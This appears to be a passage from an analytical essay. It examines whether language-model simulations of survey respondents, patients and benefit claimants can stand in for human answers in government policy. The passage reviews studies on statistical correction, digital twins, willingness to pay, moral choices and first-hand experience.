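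Their software also calculates how to split a budget between people and predictions. In an example with invented data, where the predictions were much better than those in most real tests, the best use of $5,000 was to recruit 970 people and spend the remaining $150 on predictions. This was expected to give the same precision as recruiting about 1,900 people, whereas spending the whole budget on recruitment would have bought only 1,000. So even with very good predictions, the ministry would spend nearly all its money on real people.

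Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the method on smaller samples. They used three questions from US surveys, about what people had eaten in the past day, how their standard of living compared with their parents', and whether Supreme Court justices kept politics out of their decisions. For each question they used 100 human answers to correct the simulation, with four fairly small models. Averaged over the three questions, the results were:

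| How they simulated people | Error, uncorrected | Error, full weight | Effective size, full weight | Error, tuned weight | Effective size, tuned weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with demographics | 56% | 11% | 68 | 4% | 104 |
| Prompt with a persona based on past answers | 51% | 9% | 64 | 5% | 107 |
| Model trained on the same survey's earlier waves | 35% | 7% | 63 | 3% | 102 |
| Model trained on other survey data | 86% | 19% | 57 | 3% | 101 |

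The errors are percentages of the true average. Correcting at full weight, by simply subtracting the average error, made the estimates less precise than the 100 human answers alone, so a ministry using this method would have been better off discarding the simulation. Tuning the weight avoided this loss but improved precision by only 1% to 7%. The largest single gain was 14%, on diet.

The correction cut the error from 51% to 5%, but the corrected figures came almost entirely from the 100 people. The tuning gave the simulation average weights of only about 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. The correction was much more accurate than the raw simulation but only slightly more accurate than using only the 100 people's answers. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers with enough human data to measure the error reliably would be just as happy using that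 data alone.

Krsteski and colleagues also measured their gains against an unweighted average of the human answers. Pollsters normally weight their samples to match the population's age, sex and education, which corrects some of the same chance imbalances. The gain over a weighted survey could therefore be smaller.

Simulation is difficult partly because people with the same recorded traits behave differently. Gligorić's *Valid Survey Response Simulations* gives the example of white American women in their late sixties who weigh between 60 and 70 kilograms and follow no special diet. They eat very different amounts, and a model given only these facts can't distinguish between them.

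Digital twins predicted individual differences poorly in a test by Wang and colleagues, even though they contain much more information about each person. The test used 12 experiments from the Twin-2K-500 data, each comparing two versions of a task. It measured how well the twins predicted differences between people who had seen the same version. The median correlation was 0.028, and only two of the 12 were above 0.1. The highest was 0.26, which would add at most about 7% to the effective sample size.

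Some of these twins reproduced the average human result well. In a framing experiment, which worded the same choice in two ways, the wording shifted human answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94. But the correlation between twins' and humans' answers was only 0.003, so the twins gave almost no information about which people would answer higher than others who read the same wording. In the experiment with the correlation of 0.26, the twins' average effect went in the wrong direction. A simulation's accuracy on averages is therefore a poor guide to how many interviews it can save.

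Wang and colleagues then tested whether twins could make up the shortfall when a study recruits only 90% of the people it planned for. They repeated this test 500 times for each of the 12 experiments at its actual size, and the twins never made up for the missing 10%. When they reduced the planned sample to 128 people, the twins succeeded in 17.8% of attempts on the most favourable experiment and in 3% or fewer on the others.

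The twins may have failed because their records had little to do with the tasks. To test this, Wang and colleagues used a survey of how Democrats and Republicans see each other, where a person's party is directly relevant. The best of six models, GPT-5.4, had an average correlation of 0.22. No model reduced variance by more than 6.9%, even assuming the researchers already knew the best weight. When they had to estimate the weight from a limited number of human answers, adding the predictions often made the result less precise.

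### Training the model or correcting it?

The ministry could instead use its human answers to train the model. It can't also use those answers to measure the model's error, because a trained model will match the answers it learned from better than it matches other people's. The measured error would be too small, and so would the correction.

Krsteski and colleagues looked for the best way to divide 1,000 human answers about diet between training and correction. The error was lowest with 200 for training and 800 for correction. Using more for training tended to make the estimates more precise, but the gain in precision was uncertain and the error increased. They recommend using most human answers for correction, unless the aim is to build a model for asking follow-up questions. In that case they recommend using all the answers for training, because correction changes only the final figure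 and leaves the simulated answers just as biased.

*Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports that a training method by Huang and colleagues achieved a much larger saving, reducing the real data required by 53% to 69%. Even if that held for the ministry's question, training alone gives no guarantee about the model's remaining error, so the ministry would still need fresh human answers to measure it.

### Whose answers, to which question, and when?

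The guarantee applies only to the question that the human sample answered. The ministry can't apply the 11-point correction for the child benefit plan to a question about school meals, because the model may be wrong by a different amount or in the other direction. If the ministry has 40 questions, it must carry out a survey that puts all 40 to real people.

The human sample must also come from the target population. If all 400 parents came from a parenting website, the estimate would describe that site's users, but its standard error would make it look trustworthy. The ministry can weight the answers to adjust for known differences, such as income. Hullman and colleagues describe a method by Guerdan and colleagues that remains valid if either the weighting or the model of people's answers is correct, but can fail if both are wrong.

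Wang and colleagues measured the models' errors on the survey of Democrats and Republicans, then used them to correct predictions for the Twin-2K-500 participants, who had never answered those questions. With 500 human answers, the corrected figures for five of the six models were within seven points of the original survey's results. For Llama 4 Scout they were about 29 points away, which implies that the model predicted very different attitudes for the two groups. Without answers from the Twin-2K-500 participants, nobody can tell whether the groups really differ that much or are as similar as the other five models predicted.

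Correcting a simulation's estimate for a small group requires human answers from that group. A correction based on everyone moves all groups in the same direction, including any that the simulation already estimated accurately. When Krsteski and colleagues applied an overall correction to the diet data, the error for men fell from 13.9% to 8.7%, but the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. The error fell for the other five groups they list. To correct the figure for single fathers, the ministry would have to measure the error among single fathers, and a sample of 400 parents might include only 12. Even a 14% gain in effective sample size would make those 12 equivalent to fewer than 14.

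The ministry could recruit extra single fathers, or use the simulation to decide whom to recruit. Gligorić suggests concentrating interviews where the model is least confident. This makes better use of the budget, provided the analysis accounts for some people's higher chance of selection.

A correction also goes out of date. Krsteski and colleagues took their human answers from the same survey wave they wanted to estimate, but a ministry trying to save money would be tempted to reuse an old correction. For example, approval of President Trump among Pew's twins did not change between January and April 2026, so subtracting January's nine-point error from the April figure would have repeated the January poll result and missed the three-point fall in real approval.

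The correction can fail even if opinion stays the same. The model's bias cancels only if the ministry simulates the 400 and the 10,000 by the same procedure, which van Loon and Kanopka require. If the developer updated the model between the two runs, the 58% and the 60% could contain different biases, and part of the two-point adjustment would come from the update.

Finally, calibration treats the human answers as the truth and passes on any bias they contain. Suppose a simulation had correctly estimated that about 3% of young Americans call the Holocaust a myth. Correcting it with the misleading opt-in poll on that question would have moved the estimate to about 20%. Some supposedly human answers may also now come from language models. Wang and colleagues cite work by Westwood showing that AI agents can pass the usual attention checks in online surveys and can be instructed to distort the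 results. If those agents answered much as the ministry's simulated parents did, the measured error would shrink, and the simulation would appear more accurate than it was.

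## Can people's values be learned from a simulation?

Correcting a simulation with human answers assumes that the human answers are right. An answer about how someone voted is right if it matches how they actually voted. It is harder to say what makes an answer right when a ministry asks parents how much help for older children they would give up to get more for younger ones. Most policies trade one good thing for another, so governments still need such answers, and they have a few standard ways of asking for them.

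### Putting numbers on values

Officials can use contingent valuation to estimate what a good with no market, such as a clean river, is worth to people. As the OECD describes the method, respondents state what they would pay for a hypothetical change in the good. If 50,000 households would pay an average of £12 a year in extra tax to clean up a river, the clean-up is worth £600,000 a year to them, and the council can compare that with the cost of the work.

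Health services ask people to trade years of life instead of money. In a time trade-off, an interviewer describes a state of health and asks whether the respondent would rather live in it for ten years and then die, or live for a shorter time in full health. The interviewer changes the shorter time until the respondent finds the two equally good. *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers* used this method to value life with a rare skin disease, dividing the shorter time by ten. Someone who finds seven healthy years as good as ten with constant pain therefore values life with that pain at 0.7.

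*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) used interviews with 1,200 adults to value the health states that a standard questionnaire can describe. The worst state scored −0.567, which means respondents considered it worse than being dead. NICE uses such values to compare costs with benefits when it decides which treatments the NHS in England should fund. Suppose a drug costs £40,000 and raises a patient's health from 0.5 to 0.7 for ten years. It adds the equivalent of two years in full health, at £20,000 each. If the untreated state were valued at 0.6 instead, the drug would add only one such year, at £40,000, and NICE might reject it.

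Other decisions need a ranking of goals. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between the possible results of different policies for allocating donated hearts. One policy might prevent more deaths on the waiting list, while another might do more for survival after the operation or for equity between patients. Each choice narrows down how much weight a person gives each goal. For example, if someone prefers preventing ten deaths on the waiting list to having twenty more patients alive after five years, she values one prevented death more than two extra survivors.

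The researchers used about 40 choices from each participant to work out that person's set of weights. They then had a computer search for the policy that scored best on the combined weights. By this measure, current US policy achieved 66% of the best result possible with hindsight, and the policy the computer found achieved 95%.

### Preferences formed while answering

All of these methods seem to assume that people already have a value for the interviewer to find. In the early 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that this is often doubtful. A 90% chance of winning £10 and a 10% chance of winning £90 are both worth £9 on average. Given a choice between bets like these, many people take the one they are more likely to win, but when asked to name a selling price for each, they ask more for the one with the bigger prize. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversal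 among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

Their explanation was that each question makes people think about the bets differently. Someone who has to name a price starts from the £90 and doesn't come down far enough, while someone who has to choose pays more attention to the chance of winning. Such results led to the theory of constructed preferences, which holds that people often have no ready-made value for something unfamiliar or complicated, so they work one out while answering, using whatever the question brings to mind. The theory doesn't apply to everything, since most people know without working it out that they want to avoid pain. But policy surveys tend to ask about things that few respondents have ever had to value.

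Contingent valuation has a well-known problem that fits the theory. People often offer about as much to protect a fifth of a rainforest as to protect half of it, which suggests they are expressing support for a good cause rather than putting a price on an area of forest. The OECD notes that the central debate about the method is still whether it is valid.

*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, which values health states, partly allowed for second thoughts by excluding any answers that participants said they would reconsider. The choice of question still matters. The value set comes from people imagining their own health. In *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo tested its effect on past NICE decisions. According to OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, their analysis suggests that some life-extending cancer drugs for people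 near death would look better value for money under it. Yet NICE has given such drugs less priority than before, and justified the change by what the public wants for society. OHE attributes the difference to the questions people were asked, one about their own health and the other about priorities for everyone.

### What would a simulation have to match?

If a mother has no rate at which she would trade one child's benefit for the other's until someone asks her for one, a simulation can't uncover it. At most, it can reproduce the figure she would have given in answer to one version of the question.

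A critic of substitution can also argue that a respondent forms her value during the interview. She imagines ten years of pain, tries an answer, sees that it commits her to giving up three years of life to avoid the pain, and perhaps takes it back. Her final answer is hers partly because she worked it out and had the chance to correct it. A simulation estimates the answer she would have reached, without anyone having done that thinking. Discussion with other people might have changed her answer again.

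A defender of simulation can reply that values formed on the spot may still be predictable. Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers reversed their preferences in a consistent direction, so a simulation that predicted the reversals would capture a real pattern in their choices. That may be enough for NICE, which applies the average result of a fixed procedure to every treatment. The calculation is the same whether or not any respondent held that value before being asked.

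The defender can also argue that simulation could handle constructed preferences better than surveys. A researcher can ask a model to value a river under fifty wordings, each in a separate run, whereas the same mother asked all fifty would get tired and remember her earlier answers. The values that barely change between wordings are probably the ones that people hold most firmly.

This is a strong argument, but it holds only if models react to changes in a question as people do. If they don't, the fifty answers will show which values are stable in the model and reveal little about the public.

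### Simulated willingness to pay

Most of the evidence comes from market research, where the goods are more familiar than rivers. Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2023), in *Using LLMs for Market Research*, gave people and language models the same kind of shopping choices. They used conjoint analysis, in which shoppers repeatedly choose between two products with different prices and features, or buy neither. A statistical model then estimates how much a feature adds to a product's appeal, $\beta_f$, and how much each extra dollar takes away, $\beta_p$. Willingness to pay for the feature is

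$$\text{WTP}=\frac{\beta_f}{\beta_p}$$

For fluoride in toothpaste, their pilot study gave 1.647 and 0.484, so the simulated shoppers would pay $3.40 for it. An earlier study of real shoppers had found $3.27. The main studies used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a newer model than the pilot's, and about 300 people each. These are some of the results from Brand and colleagues:

| What shoppers would pay for | People | Simulation |
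|---|---|---|
| Fluoride, pilot study | $3.27 | $3.40 |
| Deodorant without aluminium, pilot study | $1.97 | $0.91 |
| Fluoride, main study | $2.60 | $8.20 |
| Laptop memory, income under $50,000 | $17.80 | −$4.40 |
| Laptop memory, income over $150,000 | $19.40 | $99.60 |

The fluoride figures are a direct test of the defender's argument. When Brand and colleagues ran the pilot's format on GPT-3.5 Turbo, they got a valuation of $4.42, or $4.95 without the shopper's income in the prompt. The figure nearly doubled when the choices also included flavours and more combinations of brands. Real shoppers' valuations were much the same in both formats. The model had therefore constructed its answer partly from details that hardly affected people.

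The two memory figures show an exaggerated difference between rich and poor. The higher one may not be meaningful, because for shoppers earning over $150,000 the model's choices implied that a higher price made a laptop more attractive. Dividing by the effect of price makes sense only if people dislike paying more. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024), which examines how small formatting changes affect simulated choices, leaves willingness to pay undefined unless the choices show a clear dislike of higher prices.

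GPT-3.5 Turbo did particularly badly on new products. Its answers implied that shoppers would pay extra for toothpaste flavoured with pancake or cucumber, while real shoppers would have needed a discount of about $7 to accept pancake. After further training on people's answers about ordinary flavours, the model correctly implied a discount for both new flavours, but only $2.40 for pancake. The same method brought its value for a laptop with a built-in projector close to the human figure. But training on laptops made most tablet estimates worse, and it did not reproduce differences between groups. Real women would pay $249 more for a MacBook than for its rival and real men would pay $50 less, whereas the trained model estimated that women would pay $57 more and men $45 more.

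These models are now old, and GPT-4o's estimate of the projector's value was about right without extra training. But Brand and colleagues have become more cautious. In October 2025 they described their simulated estimates as realistic and comparable to human ones. In their April 2026 revision, they describe the estimates as sometimes comparable, but "often inaccurate and in some cases wrong-signed".

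Later work has found other errors of this kind. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), models acted as travel assistants and chose on a user's behalf. Their choices generally implied that users would pay more than human studies had found, and certain prompts could shift this amount. *Large Language Models for Market Research* (Wang, 2024) found that replacing human answers with simulated ones can make bias worse, and recommends combining the two statistically. *Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026) tested predictions of how much people would want in return for giving up various goods. Adding detailed information about each person made the predictions considerably more accurate, although accuracy varied between goods and groups.

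The most favourable result comes from Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They gave GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories that differed in things like income, lifespan and working conditions, and asked which life they would prefer. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

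Matching people more often than they match each other is an easier test than it sounds, because a model that always picks the majority's favourite will usually pass it. The more impressive finding is that the values Abdel Haq and colleagues derived from the model's choices were similar to the human ones for several attributes, so a current model seems able to reproduce at least some average trade-offs. They present the method as a complement to existing ones.

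### Why matching ratings is not enough

People can rate policies without having to choose between them. A mother might rate help for under-fives at 8 out of 10 and help for over-elevens at 7. Those ratings don't show whether she would accept losing £5 a week for her older child to gain £10 for her younger one, or would refuse to lose anything. Two simulations could both match her ratings but disagree about which she would do, and the child benefit plan depends on the answer.

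Predicting most choices correctly doesn't show that a model has learned people's values. *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models* (Wang, 2025) tested how well language models simulate people's choices about energy, and the best model was right 77% of the time on average. If one option is clearly better in many of the questions, a model can reach a score like that and still misjudge the price at which people would switch options.

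Health research has found a similar limit. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on trade-offs between survival, health limitations and cost. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* puts the accuracy of such predictions at about 70% for average patients with similar preferences, and describes predicting differences between patients as an open question. Both studies used artificial patients generated from real patients' answers, and these artificial patients may be more regular than real ones. Neither study simulated the time trade-off answers that NICE relies on.

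A language model may predict a person's choices no better than a simpler method does, even when it has that person's own trade-offs to work from. Zilberstein and colleagues gave language models their participants' choices about heart allocation, along with the explanations some participants had written. None of the resulting predictors was more accurate than simple weights calculated from the choices.

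### Who should get the kidney?

The dispute over moral judgement began when *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?* (Dillion et al., 2023) reported that GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 scenarios correlated at 0.95 with average human ratings. This showed that the model had learned which acts people consider worse than others. But a correlation can be that high even if one set of ratings is consistently harsher, and a high value is more likely when some acts are obviously much worse than others. Because it uses average ratings, the correlation also doesn't measure how much people disagree.

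Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, went beyond ratings and asked for a decision. They adapted a study in which two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no unhealthy habits, while Patient B has harmed their own health, for instance by drinking heavily. The researchers prompted 12 language models to answer as participants, running some both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for 19 versions in all.

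People and models gave almost the same average rating for Patient B's responsibility for the behaviour, at 4.42 out of 5 for people and 4.43 for models. In a second set of scenarios, they also had to decide who should receive the kidney. People gave it to Patient A 67.6% of the time, compared with 9.4% for models with reasoning and 24.7% for models without it. Most of the models' other answers were to decide at random. Models also rated deciding on the basis of Patient B's behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9.

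A researcher who checked only the responsibility ratings would have concluded that the simulation worked, but would have badly mispredicted what people would do with the kidney. Neither rewording the random option nor asking only for the decision changed the pattern. When models had rated Patient B as highly responsible, their written reasoning usually mentioned this but then set it aside in favour of equal treatment.

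Whether Patient B could have known the risks also affected the models' answers much more than people's, which varied little. Without reasoning, the models gave Patient A the kidney in 37.4% of cases when Patient B had known the risks, and in 12.6% when Patient B had had no access to the information. The human participants were mostly Western and educated, so people elsewhere may answer differently, but the models' answers were far from those of the only group the study could compare them with.

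Hosseini and colleagues don't claim that the human majority is right. Many people would defend a lottery between two patients with equal need, and someone might reasonably trust the models' principle more than the public's. But an official who uses the models' answer for that reason is taking moral advice from them, and shouldn't present the result as the public's values.

### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

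Doctors have relied on predictions of patients' values for decades. When a patient is unconscious or has advanced dementia and has left no instructions, doctors in most US states ask a relative or another surrogate to make the decision the patient would have made. Researchers test surrogates by giving them and patients the same hypothetical cases separately and comparing their answers.

In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) summarise their 2006 review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than the next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help. *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, cites evidence that such discussions only make surrogates less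 likely to say they don't know. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, which reports a median agreement of 71%, includes an early study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes were considerably more accurate.

Even these figures may overstate surrogates' accuracy, for the same reason that normalised accuracy overstates that of digital twins. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about treatment for a stroke. In the simplest case, 96% of surrogates correctly predicted whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5% of patients wanted the drug and 97.5% of surrogates predicted that the patient would, so about 95% of pairs would have matched by chance. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.18. In another case it was slightly below zero.

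Shalowitz and colleagues proposed predicting a patient's wishes from what similar people want. Their first version was a single rule based on surveys of Americans. It assumed that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and that otherwise they don't. The rule used no information about the particular patient, yet it was right in 78.5% of cases, while surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these cases were easier. Many of the cases gave no exact chances, so the researchers had to decide whether a description such as "unlikely" meant at least a 1% chance.

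Later versions of the idea are called patient preference predictors. Some bioethicists have suggested using a language model to build one from a patient's own writing, in effect creating a digital twin. For *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported using a predictor, but a major theme was that the surrogate should still decide how to use it. Some feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minorities.

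### The patient's own reasons

Suppose that 90% of people like a certain man would refuse a ventilator, and that he would too, because his mother spent her last months on one, unable to speak to him. A predictor that relies on that figure gets his decision right without using anything that matters to him. On one view of autonomy this is a serious fault, because respecting a person means acting on his reasons, and the predictor would have given the same answer for any man with the same profile. Ignoring his reasons can also make the prediction wrong. If doctors could offer him a ventilator that let him talk, he might accept it, but a figure based on other people's answers wouldn't show why his case had changed.

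Defenders of predictors can fairly reply that relatives often don't act on the patient's reasons either. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. If nobody knows the patient's reasons, a more accurate predictor will at least give more patients the treatment they would have chosen. Shalowitz and colleagues also suggest letting people state in advance whether they would want a relative or a predictor to decide, and a patient who had chosen the predictor would have had their own reasons for relying on it.

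Shalowitz and colleagues leave open whether the decision itself or who makes it matters more. Nobody can ask an unconscious patient what he wants, so the alternative to prediction is for someone else to decide. A ministry that wants to know what parents value can usually ask them, so the medical case for prediction supports simulating parents only when asking them isn't possible.

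## Can a simulation replace knowledge from first-hand experience?

Suppose the ministry also wants to redesign the claims process for its disability benefit, which consists of a long form followed by an interview with an assessor. Few of its officials have made a claim themselves. They could interview 30 people who have, though some will find it distressing to go over their condition again. Or they could interview 30 simulated claimants by the end of the day.

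Critics argue that simulated interviews would leave out what claimants have learned by making a claim. Three arguments support this view, and none depends on whether language models are conscious.

### Values that only experience can teach

The philosopher L. A. Paul holds that descriptions can't convey what some experiences are like. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* gives her example of the durian, a fruit that some people describe as smelling like dead rats. Someone who has only heard this doesn't know what eating a durian is like, or whether she would enjoy it. Paul (2019) makes the same point about a human invited to become a vampire. She can learn everything a human can know about vampires and still not know what being one is like. Paul calls an experience transformative if it also changes what a person wants, as becoming a parent does. The person's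 earlier preferences are then a poor guide to how she will value her new life.

Her argument is about people choosing for themselves. Applied to simulated claimants, it runs:

1. Nobody can know what some experiences are like, or how they will value them, without having them.
2. Living with a serious disability is one of these experiences.
3. A simulated claimant's answers come from descriptions and not from the experience.
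4. So simulated claimants can't tell the ministry how real claimants value, for example, help with washing.

*Expanding Transformative Experience* (2019) supports the second premise. It extends Paul's idea to experiences that arise from vulnerability, dependence and affliction, and argues that many of them build up gradually, as a long-term illness often does.

Other philosophers reject the first premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Harman's objection that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has some evidence of what being a parent is like. Paul replies that this person may already have had the transformative experience. Kind argues that a person with a good enough imagination can start from babysitting and gradually build up to imagining parenthood. These objections are least convincing for changes such as losing sight or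 hearing, where a person may have no similar experience to build on.

A researcher could test the argument by asking three groups to value the same kind of help: people who live with a disability, people who only imagine having one, and simulated respondents described as disabled. If the argument is right, the simulated answers should be closer to those of people imagining a disability than to those of people living with one. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson often found this pattern when models answered as members of identity groups.

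### What claimants see that officials miss

Standpoint theory, which feminist theorists such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed, holds that what people can see of an institution depends on their place in it. People with little power often understand workings that those in charge miss, because they have to deal with them. An official can know the rule about bad days without ever finding out how a claimant gets an assessor to apply it. The theory doesn't imply that claimants are always right. For the ministry, the argument is:

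1. Claimants learn things about the benefit system that the people who run it don't notice.
2. Nobody writes much of this down.
3. A language model learns about the system from written text.
4. So a simulation will miss some of what claimants know.

To test this, the ministry could interview both real and simulated claimants, list every factual statement about the process and look for each one in existing documents. The argument predicts that real claimants will report true facts that no document contains. These invented examples show the kind of difference to look for:

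| What written records capture | What only claimants could report |
|---|---|
| One in eight people who request the form never return it | A man gave up because his daughter had to read him the questions about using the toilet |
| Assessors must take bad days into account | People take extra painkillers to get through the interview, so the assessor sees a good day |
| Few claimants complain about errors | Some accept an error because they fear that a review would cost them the whole award |

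Even when people write about their lives, they rely on ideas that others will recognise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Barnes's point that "brave inspiration" is a readily available way for disabled people to see themselves, while "thriving person in an unconventional body" is not. The first idea probably appears far more often in a model's training data.

### Answering for what one says

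When a claimant tells officials that the assessor never asked about her bad days, they can ask for the date, check the assessor's notes and put the complaint to the assessor. She may correct herself, and if she made the story up, she has lied to them. The argument from testimony rests on this:

1. We believe a witness partly because she was there and answers for what she says.
2. A simulated claimant wasn't there, and nobody answers for what it says about its past.
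3. So the ministry needs some other reason to believe a simulated claimant.

A developer may be able to vouch for how well its model performs in general, but not for whether an assessor in Hull skipped a question last March. To test whether simulation can replace first-hand knowledge, researchers could ask real and simulated claimants for details that officials can verify, then count how many are true. The argument against simulation is weaker for anonymous opinion polls, because nobody can go back and question the respondents.

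### Nineteen researchers interview a model

In *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) came close to testing these claims. They recruited 19 researchers with interviewing experience and asked each to bring an anonymised transcript from a recent study. Each researcher wrote persona prompts for GPT-4-turbo, interviewed it for 30 to 45 minutes and compared its answers with the transcript. The sessions produced 179 questions and answers.

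The model's answers impressed many of the researchers at first. One who had studied older people found that its remarks about care homes, including those about residents' lack of control over their routines, closely matched what his participants had said. Differences appeared as the interviews went on. A researcher who studies how employers use algorithms to manage staff noticed that the simulated worker made the kind of error standpoint theory predicts, praising benefits that managers believe in but workers don't necessarily experience.

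Real participants had also rejected the researchers' assumptions. One researcher had expected ride-hailing drivers to complain that their apps gave them too little information, but some drivers said they got all they needed about their work history. The model rarely generated answers that contradicted a researcher's assumptions unless the researcher prompted it to.

Participants revealed other things only with time. Occupational therapists first told a researcher that they tried not to separate people with dementia from others, but on the fourth day they admitted that they did separate them in many activities. Another researcher said that her participants rarely volunteered details of their daily lives and came to recognise their own access needs during the interview. The model described such needs immediately, in clinical language.

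A real claimant might answer no when asked on a benefit form whether she needs help preparing food, then mention half an hour later that she eats cold meals because she can't lift a pan. If a simulated claimant reports the difficulty straight away, officials will think the question works.

Kapania and colleagues' study is limited because it used only one model, now old, with a simple prompt. The researchers who took part were mostly academics, and they knew which answers came from the model, so they may have looked harder for faults in those. The study shows that these faults occur but doesn't measure how often.

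### Other comparisons with real interviews

In *Framework-based qualitative analysis of free responses of Large Language Models*, Amirova, Fteropoulli and colleagues (2024) matched each simulated participant with a real heart-failure patient who had talked about what helped them exercise or stopped them. The main themes were strikingly similar, but the structure and tone were very different. One simulated patient, Robert, recited the World Health Organization's exercise guidelines. The study used GPT-3.5, an older model.

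A model can also cover more themes than a person does. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and model-written answers to an open survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The model-written answers mentioned a median of four themes, compared with one for the human answers, but the model-written answers were more like one another. A simulated claimant may well name more harms than a real one, but the ministry needs to know which of those harms actually happened. Naming a harm that the researcher hadn't listed is therefore a poor test by itself.

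The newest and largest comparison, *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026), used five AI interviewers to interview 450 people about weight management, Asian American identity and politics, or the use of AI at work, and then to interview simulated participants. Three experts rated excerpts for realism on a four-point scale. The simulated participants scored 3.51 and the real ones 3.34, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

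Simulated participants can now sound as realistic as real ones, but in a study by Ivey and colleagues, their knowledge of the topic came from real people. Each simulated participant had 200 invented memories, and the six about the topic were based on findings from published interviews with real people. This suited the study's purpose, which was to test how well interviewers could draw those findings out. The interviewers' results with simulated participants predicted their results with people, with an average correlation of 0.86 across 12 measures. But the study couldn't show whether a simulation would have come up with the findings without the human interviews.

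*Interviewing AI-Generated Personas* describes 16 personas built from a survey and reports accuracy above 90%, but this figure measures how well the personas' answers matched that same survey.

Ivey and colleagues also found that people who disliked a question often didn't tell the interviewer and reported it afterwards. Simulated participants tended to say that they didn't want to discuss the subject, which led the interviewer to move on. Similarly, *High-accuracy prediction of mental health scores from English BERT embeddings* notes that accounts of mental illness written by models are usually coherent and explicit about symptoms, while real patients may deny their symptoms or describe them in fragments. If the ministry tested its assessment on simulated claimants with depression, it could wrongly conclude that assessors would rarely miss the condition.

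### Does prediction need experience?

An actuary can predict how many people will have heart attacks without having had one. Similarly, a model might use what thousands of claimants have said to predict what other claimants value. An article from QUT, an Australian university, describes research in which GPT-4 predicted the results of US survey experiments, and its predictions correlated strongly with the real results. The article cautions, however, that useful forecasts are not the same as understanding.

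This reply defeats Paul's argument as a general objection to simulation, because the descriptions a model learns from can include how people valued an experience after having it. The argument still applies where no such descriptions exist. In the first months of the Covid pandemic, for example, nobody had described living with long Covid for a year.

Moss's work on probability suggests a further limit. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, half of the people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who plans to decline one would be wrong to rely on the 50% figure. Simulated claimants could likewise match claimants in general but be wrong about people whose condition changes from day to day. The ministry might not realise that these people were different until some of them said so.

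Wang and Siu (2026), in *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, found that simulations built from in-depth interviews approximated a group's reactions to ideas for new AI products, but not the reactions of the particular people interviewed. Digital twins were already known to have the same weakness.

### How much experience is written down?

Claimants write a great deal about their experiences in online forums, memoirs and evidence to tribunals. A model may have learned from more of these accounts than an official could hear in a career. The similar themes in Amirova and colleagues' study and the researchers' surprise in Kapania and colleagues' study both support this. If a benefit has existed for ten years, somebody has probably posted about taking extra painkillers before the interview, and that post may be in the model's training data. The premise that nobody writes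 much of this down may therefore be largely false for a well-documented institution.

A simulation is more likely to miss things that people have a reason to hide. One researcher recalled an artist who told her that his creative process started with magic mushrooms or cannabis, and she doubted she could get a model to say so. Claimants who fear losing their money have an even stronger reason to keep quiet in public, though some might tell an interviewer they trust.

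A researcher who studies gig workers pointed out that users can't tell whether a model has learned from a drivers' forum or from the testimonials on a company's website. Even if the model has learned what claimants know, the ministry can't tell a claimant's observation from an official's assumption in a simulated answer, so the testimony argument still holds despite this reply. A forum post has an author who might answer a question about it, but a model that blends thousands of posts loses that connection. If the ministry can't interview anyone, its officials would often do better to read the posts themselves.

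### Speaking for other people

Without a simulation, the ministry still might not talk to claimants. An official who has never been disabled might guess what they need. Human researchers also speak for people unlike themselves, and their samples have gaps. One of the researchers in Kapania and colleagues' study recruited participants through social media, and the exercise made her realise she might be missing people with little online presence, as the model might. A simulation that replaces an official's guess could well bring the ministry closer to what claimants know, and standpoint theory gives no reason to prefer the guess.

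The reply is weaker when the simulation replaces interviews. A researcher who misunderstands claimants can go back to them, and they can tell her she is wrong.

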